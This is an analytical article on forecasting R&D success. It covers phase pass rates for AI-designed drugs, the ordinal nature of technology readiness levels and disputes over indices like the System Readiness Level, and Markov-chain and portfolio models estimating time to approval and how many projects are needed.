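Some drug companies now use AI to choose targets or design molecules. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase I 75% of the time in the latest three-year period, substantially more often than other programmes at similar companies. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished Phase III to compare. The group is small because IQVIA included only programmes whose use of AI it could verify. Success rates across the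 whole industry didn't change.

The main academic analysis, by Jayatunga and colleagues, shows the same pattern. It covers 75 drugs from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase I results succeeded, as did four of the ten with Phase II results. With samples this small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase I and from 12% to 74% in Phase II. The Phase II result is therefore compatible with either a large improvement or a large decline.

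*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, suggests a reason for the difference between the phases. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic, and AI may be good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and if the target is wrong, a better molecule won't help. This fits with the finding that genetic evidence for a target best predicts success in the phases where AI has so far shown no advantage.

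AI-derived programmes may do better in Phase I because most of them work with familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes this argument to Bender and colleagues. Roland's description of the IQVIA programmes supports it, since the largest share used AI to design a molecule, usually for a known target. A fair test would compare these programmes with conventional ones that aim at equally familiar targets.

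What counts as success in Phase I is also unclear. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the AI-designed drug DSP-1181 had a good safety profile in Phase I, but that its developer discontinued it. The drug therefore succeeded if the criterion is safety, but not if the criterion is whether development continued. The same review concludes that AI-derived drugs have moved through trials at about the same rate as others, which conflicts with the analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues.

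Results from later trials are mixed. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, was developed using AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that in a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients in China, the drug was well tolerated and its benefit grew with the dose. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that showed limited efficacy, and a programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested that the approach wouldn't work.

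Even a lasting advantage in Phase I would have a limited effect on the whole pipeline. If a programme passed Phase I 75% of the time and had Citeline's average success rates in later stages, its likelihood of approval would be 10.6%, compared with 6.7% now. The industry's average likelihood of approval was also about 10.6% in 2003–2011, and its programmes passed Phase I 75% of the time in 2006–2008.

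## Why readiness levels cannot be averaged or converted into durations

Drug researchers can multiply pass rates and add up years because both are real quantities, but readiness levels only put technologies in order. The step from TRL 3 to 4 needn't be the same size as the step from TRL 7 to 8, so when engineers have averaged, subtracted or multiplied levels to rate whole systems, the results can depend on how NASA happened to number the levels.

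### Ordinal scales and the relabelling test

Averaging readiness levels or converting them into durations breaks a rule that comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of British scientists spent seven years debating whether a sensation such as loudness could be measured, without agreeing on what "measure" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed to settle the debate by sorting scales into four types, according to how much their numbers can be changed without losing information.

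| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which group something belongs to | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap of labels |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Any relabelling that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Length, duration | Multiplying by a positive constant |

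The TRL scale is *ordinal*, meaning its numbers give an order but not the size of the steps between them. NASA could have numbered its levels 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 81 without changing the order of any technologies. Any conclusion that changes under this relabeling came from the labels, not the technologies.

In a hypothetical example, system A has two components at TRL 4 and one at TRL 9, while system B has three components at TRL 6.

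| | Component levels | Average TRL | Average with squared labels | Median TRL | Lowest TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4, 4, 9 | 5.7 | 37.7 | 4 | 4 |
| System B | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 36.0 | 6 | 6 |

B has the higher average with NASA's numbers, but A has the higher average with their squares. The six components are the same in both cases, so the average can't show which system is more mature. The median and the lowest level don't have this problem, because B stays ahead on both with any labels that increase with readiness.

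Averages rank two systems reliably only when, after sorting each system's component levels from lowest to highest, every level in one is at least as high as its counterpart in the other. For example, a system at 5, 6 and 7 has a higher average than one at 4, 6 and 6 under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. But a manager can see that ranking without calculating an average.

Stevens tolerated averages of ordinal data, noting that most psychological scales were ordinal and that averaging them often gave useful results. But the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Anyone who averages readiness levels therefore needs a reason to think the steps are roughly equal, or evidence that the averages predict something useful.

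### Indices that calculate with the levels

The simplest index is the cost-weighted average TRL that Dubos and colleagues used in their study of schedule slippage. They justified weighting by cost by arguing that cheap components are either unimportant or already mature, and so rarely delay a schedule. They rounded the average down, for example from 4.62 to 4, because they argued that the least mature of the expensive components cause the delays.

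El-Khoury and Kenley object that cost doesn't show how critical a component is. Suppose that 80% of a spacecraft's cost is in parts at TRL 7 and 20% is in a sensor at TRL 3. The cost-weighted average is 6.2, which rounds to 6, but the spacecraft can't fly without the sensor. Dubos and colleagues considered using the lowest level instead but rejected it because it ignores how much money goes into each component.

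Mankins proposed the Integrated Technology Index in 2002 to rank competing designs for advanced systems. For *n* technologies, it is

ITI = Σ (ΔTRL × R&D³ × TNV) / *n*

Here ΔTRL is the number of levels a technology still has to advance, R&D³ rates how hard that will be, and TNV, the technology need value, rates how important the technology is. Subtracting levels breaks the rule, and so does averaging the products. Going from TRL 2 to 4 and going from TRL 6 to 8 both give a ΔTRL of 2, but in Peisen's data the first took 2.6 years on average and the second took 4.8.

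The System Readiness Level (SRL) is the most elaborate of the three. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, designed it because components that work separately can still fail together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because one piece of software used metric units and another used English ones. Sauser and colleagues therefore combined TRLs with integration readiness levels (IRLs), which rate the connection between two components from 1, where engineers have identified an interface, to 9, where the connection has worked in a mission. The calculation has four steps:

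1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they lie between 0 and 1. A component's connection to itself counts as 1, and a connection that the design doesn't include counts as 0.
2. For each component, multiply the TRL of every component it connects to, including itself, by the IRL of the connection, and add up the products.
3. Divide the sum by the number of connections, again including the one to itself.
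4. Average the results for all the components.

The final number is meant to show which phase of acquisition a system belongs in. For example, a score from 0.60 to 0.79 corresponds to system development and demonstration, and one from 0.80 to 0.89 to production. Sauser and colleagues derived these ranges from sample systems and were still validating them. They tried the method on a system of 20 technologies being developed for a family of Navy surface ships to link command and control with unmanned vehicles and sensors. With made-up readiness values, the system scored 0.76.

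In the same example, one technology at TRL 9 scored only 0.58 because both of its connections were at IRL 5 and both neighbouring components were at TRL 6. Sauser and colleagues present the low score as a strength, since the TRL alone would not have shown the weak connections. But if the neighbours were at TRL 9 and the connections stayed the same, the score would rise to 0.70, which is in the next phase. The score therefore combines the technology's own TRL, the IRLs of its connections and the TRLs of its neighbours, which a manager would want to see separately.

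### The dispute over the System Readiness Level

The systems engineer Edouard Kujawski became the index's main critic. In a conference talk, *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, Kujawski (2010) gave an example with three components at TRL 9, 6 and 6. The first and second are connected at IRL 1, the second and third at IRL 7, and the first and third are not connected. Adding a connection between the first and third at IRL 9 raises the SRL from 0.52 to 0.58. It also raises the third component's own score from 0.59 to 0.73, although its TRL corresponds to only 0.67.

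Adding a proven connection doesn't make the three components more mature or improve the connection at IRL 1, which may be the system's most serious problem. This weakens the argument that a proven connection is good news and ought to raise the score. In his later journal article, *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) called matrix operations on ordinal ratings "meaningless" and warned that several major defence programmes had adopted the index without enough scrutiny.

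Sauser and colleagues had themselves acknowledged the index's core limitation, which is that it turns ordinal ratings into numbers, as a student's grade point average does. Kujawski replied that even a grade average doesn't multiply grades. He added that a student's good marks can make up for a bad one, but a mature engine can't make up for a critical sensor that doesn't work.

Sauser's group also argued that averaging is better than taking the lowest score, because the lowest score hides which components are ahead of the rest. Managers could move money from those components to the ones that are behind. This is a good argument for showing managers all the scores, but it doesn't support averaging them.

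Sauser also defended the index on practical grounds, writing to Kujawski in 2010 that it had been working well for all of the group's customers. This resembles the "pragmatic sanction" that Stevens allowed for technically improper averages, but satisfied customers are weak evidence that the index is useful. It would be better evidence if programmes with higher scores later had smaller overruns. Sauser and colleagues cite case studies, including the Mars Climate Orbiter and the European rocket Ariane 5, in which the integration levels would have pointed to the weak areas. Even though the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, these cases support rating the connections, but not the multiplication.

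Later researchers tried to repair the index. Tan, Ramirez-Marquez and Sauser (2011), in *A probabilistic approach to system maturity assessment*, used probabilities to reduce the effect of subjective ratings, but this does not solve the ordinal problem. McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, suggested replacing matrix algebra with tropical algebra, in which addition takes the place of multiplication. In her dissertation, *A System Engineering Approach to Mathematical Properties of System Readiness Level*, McConkie argues that adding ordinal numbers is more meaningful than multiplying them. But sums also fail the relabelling test. A component at TRL 9 with a connection at IRL 3 has the same sum, 12, as one with 6 for both. Squaring the labels keeps their order but breaks the tie, giving sums of 90 and 72.

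### Conrow's calibration

Conrow tried to replace the labels with numbers whose distances mean something. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, used the analytic hierarchy process, a method that turns judgements about pairs into a set of numbers. Experts compared the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels, and the method found the nine numbers that best matched their answers. He scaled these so that TRL 9 stayed at 9, then fitted a curve:

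adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

| TRL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 6.49 | 9.09 |

The original numbers differ from the experts' values by 166% on average, mostly because they overstate the lower levels. On the adjusted scale, system A from the first example averages 3.8 and system B averages 2.9, so the ranking reverses again. The curve fits the experts' numbers closely (R² = 0.997), but this doesn't show that the experts were right.

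El-Khoury and Kenley question what it means for an expert to say that TRL 9 is 2.5 times more mature than TRL 6, since maturity has several dimensions and no single unit. A meaningful question would be how much more likely a programme is to meet its schedule, or to overrun its budget, from one level than from another. They still think the calibration captures a general tendency for the distances between levels to grow higher up the scale.

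The distances between readiness levels depend heavily on what is measured. On Conrow's scale, the step from TRL 8 to 9 is about 31 times as large as the step from TRL 1 to 2. In Peisen's data, both steps took a median of one year. According to the podcast Lab to Market Leadership, Mankins regards the step from TRL 1 to 2 as the hardest of all.

*On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design* (Fahimian and Behdinan, 2017) makes a similar criticism of Conrow and uses development time as the measure instead. It takes seven of Peisen's technologies that had reached TRL 6 and compares how long each had been in development when it reached each level. For a heat-resistant seal called the Carbon-6 thermal barrier, the resulting value for TRL 6 was about twice the value for TRL 2, while for another engine seal it was about six times as large. This difference undermines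 the use of one conversion formula for all technologies.

Even they misread their coefficients, which measure total time since the start, not the length of a step. The thermal barrier took 0.4 years to go from TRL 1 to 2 and 0.2 years to go from TRL 5 to 6, but they concluded that the later step took twice as long. They also had to assume that every technology spent one year reaching TRL 1. The thermal barrier went from TRL 1 to 6 in only 1.9 years, so without the assumed year its total time to TRL 6 would be almost five times its total time to TRL 2, rather than twice.

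### The difficulty of the remaining work

Even a perfectly calibrated scale would measure only past progress, not the difficulty of the remaining work. Among the technologies Peisen studied, the Surface Movement Advisor, a system for managing aircraft on the ground at airports, took 1.3 years to go from TRL 6 to TRL 9, while the supercritical wing, which is shaped to reduce drag near the speed of sound, took 14 years.

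A TRL also doesn't measure how serious a failure would be. Fahimian and Behdinan report that the Hughes satellite that had met its cost and schedule targets in GAO's 1999 study later lost solar array power in orbit, after launches between 1999 and 2001. The owners of six satellites filed insurance claims totalling $1.04 billion. Fahimian and Behdinan blame calculations with ordinal numbers, but a better explanation is that a technology can reach TRL 6 and still have an expensive failure in service.

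Two scales are meant to measure how difficult the remaining development is. Mankins introduced the Research and Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D³) in 1998. Its five levels range from work that is almost certain to succeed to work that needs a fundamental breakthrough. At Level IV, a normal research effort has about a 50% chance of success, so the planner should pursue several approaches and start early enough to switch to a different system design if they all fail. The Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD²), which James Bilbro developed at NASA, has nine levels, which are based on how closely the remaining development resembles work that engineers have done before.

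Both scales complement a TRL by rating the difficulty of the remaining work. A technology at TRL 6 with a 50% chance of success may be a riskier choice than one at TRL 3 with easy work ahead. But difficulty ratings are forecasts. An assessor can check a TRL against a test report, but can check a difficulty rating only after the work is finished. R&D³ is more useful to a pipeline model because its levels come with probabilities, which planners can multiply. Mankins's index uses the rating itself, which, like a TRL, is a rank.

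### Calculations that pass the test

Durations can be added and averaged because time is on a ratio scale. A forecaster can use the levels only to mark when each transition starts and ends, then calculate with the measured years in between. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022) do this for the US nuclear weapons stockpile in *Using TRLs to Predict the Future*. They use historical dates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a possible duration for each remaining step and adds the durations up. This gives a range of finishing dates that wouldn't change if the levels were renumbered.

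Researchers who want to relate readiness to overruns can treat each level as a separate category, as El-Khoury and Kenley suggest. The regression then estimates an average for each level, and the differences between levels can be any size. When the regression uses TRL numbers instead, a straight line assumes that each level reduces slippage by the same number of percentage points, and the exponential curve of Dubos and colleagues assumes that each level reduces it by the same proportion. For the 28 NASA programmes, using categories would return the observed averages, including the large drop between TRL 5 and 6 that the exponential curve smooths over. These estimates would be less precise than the curve's, because each average rests on only a few programmes. The categories also still come from the cost-weighted average, so any errors in that index would affect the regression.

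For a whole system, the lowest component level can replace the average. Kujawski recommends reporting the lowest TRL together with the lowest IRL, which are 6 and 1 in his example and immediately show the weak connection. He also suggests a table that counts the components and connections at each level, to distinguish a system with one immature part from a system with ten. El-Khoury and Kenley also prefer the minimum to the average, but they list the SRL as another acceptable option, which is hard to reconcile with their own objection to arithmetic on ordinal numbers.

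The lowest level across all components can understate a system's readiness when some components are alternatives. If engineers are developing two sensors for the same purpose, one at TRL 4 and one at TRL 7, the system needs only one of them, so the higher level counts. The planner should take the highest level among the alternatives for each function, then the lowest level across the functions. Both operations only compare levels, so they pass the relabelling test. But neither gives a date, and Kujawski acknowledges that his simple measures don't estimate the time or cost of reaching the next stage. The component with the lowest level may not even finish last. A sensor at TRL 4 with one year of work left will be ready before an engine at TRL 6 that needs five.

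## Computing expected time to success and the number of projects needed

The paint example in the first section gave a single project's chance of success and the time it takes. A planner also needs to know how long the first success will take if a new project replaces every failure, and how many projects to start to be reasonably sure that at least one succeeds.

### The clinical pipeline as a Markov chain

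An *absorbing Markov chain* models a project that moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches a final state, where it stays. For a drug, the temporary states are the three clinical phases and regulatory review, and the final states are approval and abandonment. If each step of the chain is one gate, Chancellor's success rates for 2014–2023 give the transition matrix below. Each row gives a drug's current state and the probability of each possible next state.

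| From | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Approved | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 0 | 0.473 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.527 |
| Phase II | 0 | 0 | 0.280 | 0 | 0 | 0.720 |
| Phase III | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.550 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.918 | 0.082 |

The four columns for the temporary states form a square matrix, *Q*, and the last two columns form another, *R*. Multiplying *Q* by itself gives the chance of being in each temporary state after two gates, multiplying by *Q* again gives the chance after three, and so on. Adding all these up gives the *fundamental matrix*:

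*N* = *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + *Q*³ + … = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which counts the project's starting state as one visit. Each entry of *N* is the average number of times that a project starting in the row's state visits the column's state. A drug in this chain never goes back, so it visits each phase at most once, and each entry is the probability of reaching the column's phase from the row's.

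| Starting in | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1 | 0.473 | 0.132 | 0.073 |
| Phase II | 0 | 1 | 0.280 | 0.154 |
| Phase III | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.550 |
| Review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying *N* by *R* gives the chance of ending in each final state. For a drug entering Phase I, the chance of approval is 0.073 × 0.918, or 6.7%, the same as multiplying the four rates. The matrix is more useful when projects can return to an earlier stage, because *N* includes the repeated visits and the product of the rates doesn't.

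Multiplying *N* by a column of ones, written *N*·1, adds up each row and gives the expected number of steps. A drug entering Phase I goes through 1.68 phases on average. To get years, the planner replaces the ones with the length of each phase. Terry, Yamey and colleagues (2018), in *Funding global health product R&D*, give 1.8, 3.4 and 3.1 years for the three phases of a new drug that acts on a novel target in a well-understood disease. If review takes another year, which is an assumption, the expected time is

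1.8 + 0.473 × 3.4 + 0.132 × 3.1 + 0.073 × 1 = 3.9 years

This is the average time until a drug is approved or abandoned. A drug that wins approval goes through all four stages and takes 9.3 years, while an abandoned one takes 3.5 years on average. *Introducing the Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index (P3i)*, from the data company Evaluate, also gives 9.3 years from Phase I to approval for 2016–25. The exact match is partly luck, because the phase lengths used here come from an earlier period and one type of drug.

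### How long until the first success

A company waits longer than either figure for its first approval, on average, because most of its drugs fail and it has to start again. If it develops one drug at a time and begins a new one as soon as the last one fails, it needs 15 drugs on average. Of these, 14 fail after 3.5 years each and one succeeds after 9.3 years, so the company waits about 58 years. In general, the expected wait is the average time per project divided by the chance of success, here 3.9 years / 0.067.

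Running projects in parallel shortens the wait, but less than proportionally. With the same fixed phase lengths and immediate replacement, a company that always has five drugs in development waits about 17 years on average for a success, and one with 15 waits about 11. No drug can finish in less than 9.3 years, so even unlimited projects would shorten the second company's wait by less than two years. A planner who needs a result in under 9.3 years has to shorten the stages or start with projects that are already further along.

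### Geometric and lognormal durations

The chain above has one step per gate. In many published models, each step is instead a fixed period of time, so a project can also stay where it is. One example is *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques* (Fernandez, Stein and Lo, 2012), which proposes a fund that would pool many cancer drugs. It uses 733 cancer compounds that entered trials between 1990 and 2011 to estimate the chance that a drug moves on, stays or is withdrawn in any six-month period. The time in a state and the chance of approval in the table below are calculated from its matrix of these chances.

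| State | Chance of staying another six months | Average time in the state | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 50.0% | 1.0 year | 14% |
| Phase I | 80.8% | 2.6 years | 20% |
| Phase II | 84.5% | 3.2 years | 27% |
| Phase III | 84.8% | 3.3 years | 56% |
| Review | 56.7% | 1.2 years | 95% |

A drug's expected time from Phase I to approval or withdrawal, given by *N*·1, is 12.2 periods, or 6.1 years. Drugs that succeed take 9.5 years on average, close to the 9.3 years in the simpler chain.

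The Markov chain gives realistic average durations but an unrealistic spread, because the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the project has been there. A drug that has just entered Phase II has a 15.5% chance of leaving within six months, and a drug still there in its tenth year has the same chance of leaving in the next six months. Durations therefore follow a *geometric distribution*, in which the shortest duration is always the most likely. If ten drugs enter Phase II together, there is an 81% chance that at least one leaves within six months, which is unrealistic for a trial that has to recruit patients, treat them and analyse the results.

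A *semi-Markov model* corrects this by drawing the time a project spends in a state from a separate distribution, which can have any shape. The transition matrix still determines which state the project enters next. A lognormal distribution is a natural choice because transition times between readiness levels are roughly lognormal. The table compares three models of a stage that takes 3.2 years on average. The *σ* of 0.9 fits NASA's step from TRL 1 to 2, and 0.5 is an assumed value for work with a more predictable length.

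| Model | Finished within six months | Finished within a year | Still running after ten years | Still running after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 15.5% | 29% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Lognormal, *σ* = 0.5 | under 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Lognormal, *σ* = 0.9 | 5% | 20% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

All three models give the same chance of success and the same average time, so a planner who only wants those can use the plain chain. The choice of model matters for deadlines, because the chain overestimates the chance of a very quick result and, compared with the wider lognormal distribution, underestimates the chance of a delay of decades, such as the tiltrotor's 22 years between TRL 5 and 6.

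The choice of distribution also matters for projects that are already late. In the Markov chain, the expected remaining time for a project that has spent ten years in the stage is 3.2 years, the same as on its first day. It is 5.4 years with the wider lognormal distribution and 1.9 years with the narrower one. Whether a long delay implies a longer remaining time therefore depends on how skewed the durations are, which samples as small as NASA's measure poorly.

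A semi-Markov model can also give failed and successful projects different durations, which would fit Wong and colleagues' finding that Phase II trials were shorter for drugs that did not advance. But it usually draws each stage's duration independently. In the NASA data, technologies that were slow in one early step tended to be slow in the next, so long total times would be more common than such a model predicts.

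Modellers usually calculate the distribution of the total time by simulation, because a sum of lognormal durations has no simple formula. Reeves, Kayat and Lim, in *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, used Monte Carlo simulation to model the transitions up to TRL 6 for NASA's Constellation programme, which was meant to return people to the Moon. Because a lunar habitat or rover needs several new technologies, its development can start only when the slowest of them is ready. With invented data, the habitat met its planned date of 2020 in 68% of the runs, and a pressurised supply module met the same date in 38%.

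In that model, an element whose technologies finish early still starts on the planned date, so early finishes never make up for late ones. This is realistic for a programme with fixed budgets. But Reeves and colleagues assumed normally distributed transition times, as Pham did. A lognormal distribution would make very long delays more common, especially for elements that depend on many technologies.

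### The number of projects needed

If each project has a chance *p* of success, it has a chance 1 − *p* of failure. If projects fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of projects needed for a chosen chance of success, *c*:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The number of projects needed has to be rounded up to a whole number. The table uses Citeline's likelihood of approval, Wong and colleagues' higher estimate, and the 20% implied by Fernandez, Stein and Lo's matrix.

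| Chance that one entrant succeeds | Entrants for one expected success | Entrants for an even chance | Entrants for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 15 | 10 | 34 |
| 13.8% | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 11 |

At Citeline's rate, ten entrants give an almost exactly even chance of at least one success, and an eleventh raises it to 53%. The 15 entrants needed for one expected success give only a 65% chance of at least one, because the average includes cases with two or more successes, which balance the 35% of cases with none. A planner who needs one working product and has no use for a second should therefore use the chance of at least one success instead of the expected number.

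The estimate of *p* matters as much as the formula. A planner who assumes the 13.8% success rate and starts 16 drugs expects about a 90% chance of at least one success, but if the true rate is 6.7%, the chance is only 67%.

Even a portfolio with a steady average produces successes irregularly. Yu (2012), in *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, modelled the work that precedes clinical trials at a drug company. In his simulation, projects passed or failed each gate at random, and the successful ones arrived in clusters separated by unproductive periods, which managers can easily mistake for a decline in research quality. A company that always had 15 drugs in clinical development would average about one approval every four years, but would have a roughly 14% chance of no approval in any given eight-year period.

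Unlike the formula, Yu's model accounts for projects sharing staff. A project with half its intended staff takes twice as long to reach its next gate, so adding projects without adding people slows them all down. Yu found that hiring more scientists stops increasing output beyond a certain group size. But he had assumed that larger groups spend more of their time on reports and meetings, because output would otherwise have grown without limit. The result therefore shows how coordination would limit output but doesn't measure how much time groups spend on it.

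### Projects that fail together

The formula doesn't hold when several projects depend on the same idea. If a protein plays no part in a disease, every drug designed to treat the disease by acting on that protein will fail. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several projects fail.

Suppose that a whole approach has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case all its projects fail. If the approach is right, each project succeeds independently with chance *q*, so

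chance of at least one success = 0.7 × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches 70% but can't exceed it. For a fair comparison with independent projects, *q* has to be 9.6%, which gives a single project the same 6.7% chance of success (0.7 × 9.6%). The table compares putting all projects into one approach with splitting them evenly between two, each with an independent 30% chance of being wrong.

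| Projects | All independent | One approach | Two approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 44% | 48% |
| 20 | 75% | 61% | 69% |
| 34 | 90% | 68% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 70% | 91% |

With ten projects, splitting them between two approaches raises the chance of success by only three percentage points, because the main risk is that each project fails for its own reasons. With 100 projects, it raises the chance by 21 points. The chance of success with two approaches cannot exceed 91%, because there is a 9% chance that both are wrong. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 75 projects across two approaches, 44 across three or 40 across four, while 34 would be enough if the projects were independent.

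Splitting projects between two approaches can raise the chance of success even if the second approach is less promising. If the second has a 60% chance of being wrong, putting 17 projects into each gives a 71% chance of success, compared with 68% from putting all 34 into the better one. This works only if the approaches are wrong for different reasons. If they share an assumption that turns out to be false, both fail.

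Each failure also lowers the chance that an approach is right. After ten straight failures, that chance falls from 70% to 46%, and the chance that the next project succeeds falls from 6.7% to 4.4%. After 34 failures, the approach has only a 7% chance of being right. If project outcomes were independent, the eleventh project would be as likely to succeed as the first. A planner who can run projects in sequence should therefore move to another approach after a series of failures, though doing so takes time.

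Past pass rates can't show how large the common risk is. An average of 6.7% could come from 100 separate ideas that each have a small chance of success, or from a few shared ideas that either work or don't. To tell which, a researcher would have to group past projects by approach and check whether successes cluster within groups.

Investors usually describe this dependence with a correlation. If every pair of projects in a portfolio has the same correlation *ρ*, the portfolio reduces risk only as much as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent projects would. With a correlation of 20%, 150 projects reduce risk only as much as about five independent ones. Fernandez, Stein and Lo used these figures in two parts of their proposal.

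Fernandez and colleagues introduce their argument with an example of 150 independent drug projects that each cost $200 million and have a 5% chance of success. A failed project loses its whole investment, but the portfolio has a 99.95% chance of at least one success. They calculate that the standard deviation of the annual return falls from 423% for one project to 35% for all 150. With a 20% correlation between returns, it would fall only to about 190%. They acknowledge that correlation limits the benefit of diversification, and their main simulation assumes a 20% correlation between the market values of the drugs. That makes prices fall together, but a shared scientific mistake would also make the drugs themselves fail together. *Financing correlated drug development projects* extends the fund to correlated projects.

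### Published portfolio models

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and Dunwiddie, 2010), a study from the drug company Eli Lilly, provided the method behind many later models of drug research. According to IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity*, which used the method for 14 large companies, the modeller works backwards from one approval, dividing by each stage's pass rate to find how many projects must enter that stage. Multiplying each number by that stage's cost per project and adding the results gives the cost of one approval. The modeller then uses the stage durations to add the cost of capital, because money spent years before approval could have earned a return elsewhere. At 10% a year, a dollar spent 9.3 years before approval counts as about $2.40.

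The table applies the backward calculation to Citeline's rates, using costs from two of the models in this section. Terry and colleagues' costs are for an innovative new drug, and Fernandez and colleagues' costs are for cancer drugs.

| Stage | Projects per approval | Cost per project, Terry and colleagues | Cost per project, Fernandez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 15.0 | $4.8 million | $19 million |
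| Phase II | 7.1 | $6.1 million | $50 million |
| Phase III | 2.0 | $34.5 million | $188 million |
| Review | 1.1 | not included | not included |
| Clinical cost per approval | | $183 million | $1.0 billion |

The number of projects is the same in both cases, but the cost differs more than fivefold before adding any cost of capital. Terry and colleagues describe their costs as those of a highly efficient organisation and leave out manufacturing development and regulatory fees. Yu reports that Paul and colleagues also found that optimising a promising molecule before the clinical phases accounts for a significant share of the cost of each launch. The calculation above leaves out this cost because it starts at Phase I.

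The Portfolio-to-Impact model applies similar arithmetic to diseases that mostly affect poor countries. Terry and colleagues developed it for the Special Programme for Research and Training in Tropical Diseases, which the World Health Organization hosts. It divides medical products into 11 types and gives each type a cost, length and pass rate for each phase, based on more than 25,000 product candidates and interviews with experts. The table shows what the published pass rates and lengths imply for six of the types, up to the end of Phase III.

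| Product type | Chance of success | Years | Candidates per expected success | Candidates for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug for a new use, safety already known | 31% | 4.3 | 3 | 7 |
| New drug, proven target | 10% | 10.9 | 10 | 21 |
| Simple vaccine | 9% | 9.5 | 11 | 25 |
| New drug, novel target, disease understood | 5% | 11.0 | 20 | 44 |
| Complex vaccine | 2.8% | 12.5 | 36 | 81 |
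| New drug, novel target, disease not understood | 2.5% | 11.1 | 40 | 92 |

The existing drugs start in Phase II and the others before human trials, which explains much of the difference. Terry and colleagues used the model to plan a fund that would start in 2017 and launch products by 2030. They concluded that the fund would need at least $100 million a year, which could support 25 to 40 projects. It could launch more than ten repurposed drugs, or a smaller mix that includes one new drug against a proven target. An innovative product would be unlikely, partly because a path of 11 or 12 years leaves time only for candidates that start in the first year or two.

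The model is deterministic, so it calculates an expected number of launches without a range of possible outcomes. Terry and colleagues advise rounding this number because a product either launches or doesn't. Rounding up or down hides risk. For example, 0.4 expected launches becomes zero, although the chance of at least one launch is about a third. If three diseases each have 0.4 expected launches, all three round to zero, although their total is 1.2. Terry and colleagues present the model as a tool for comparing funding strategies, not for predicting individual products.

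*Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (Young and colleagues, 2018) adapted the model and applied it to the actual pipeline. Terry and colleagues report that moving 538 candidates through it would cost about $16.3 billion and lead to about 128 launches, with a range of 89 to 160. The adapted model predicted very few complex new drugs and that highly effective vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria were unlikely. The useful result for a funder is this imbalance between diseases, which the total number of launches doesn't show.

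Gouglas, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases*, estimated the cost of having a vaccine candidate ready for each of 11 epidemic diseases. They assembled 224 candidates, from preclinical work to Phase II. They estimated that taking one vaccine from preclinical work to the end of Phase IIa, the early part of Phase II, costs $31–68 million if nothing fails. Getting at least one vaccine that far for each disease would cost at least $2.8–3.7 billion, or about $250–340 million per disease. The range around the total is wide, from $1.2 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate assumes that enough candidates are available, so money alone might not achieve the target.

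Having enough candidates for one expected success per target does not make success on every target likely, especially when there are many targets. Suppose that each of 11 diseases had 15 vaccine candidates, each with a 6.7% chance of success, which gives one expected success per disease. Each disease would then have a 65% chance of getting a vaccine, but the chance that all 11 got one would be under 1%. On average, about seven would. A plan to cover every disease therefore needs many more candidates than a plan to produce 11 vaccines in total. Vu, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), including Lo, later examined whether a portfolio of the 141 preclinical candidates from this study was economically feasible.

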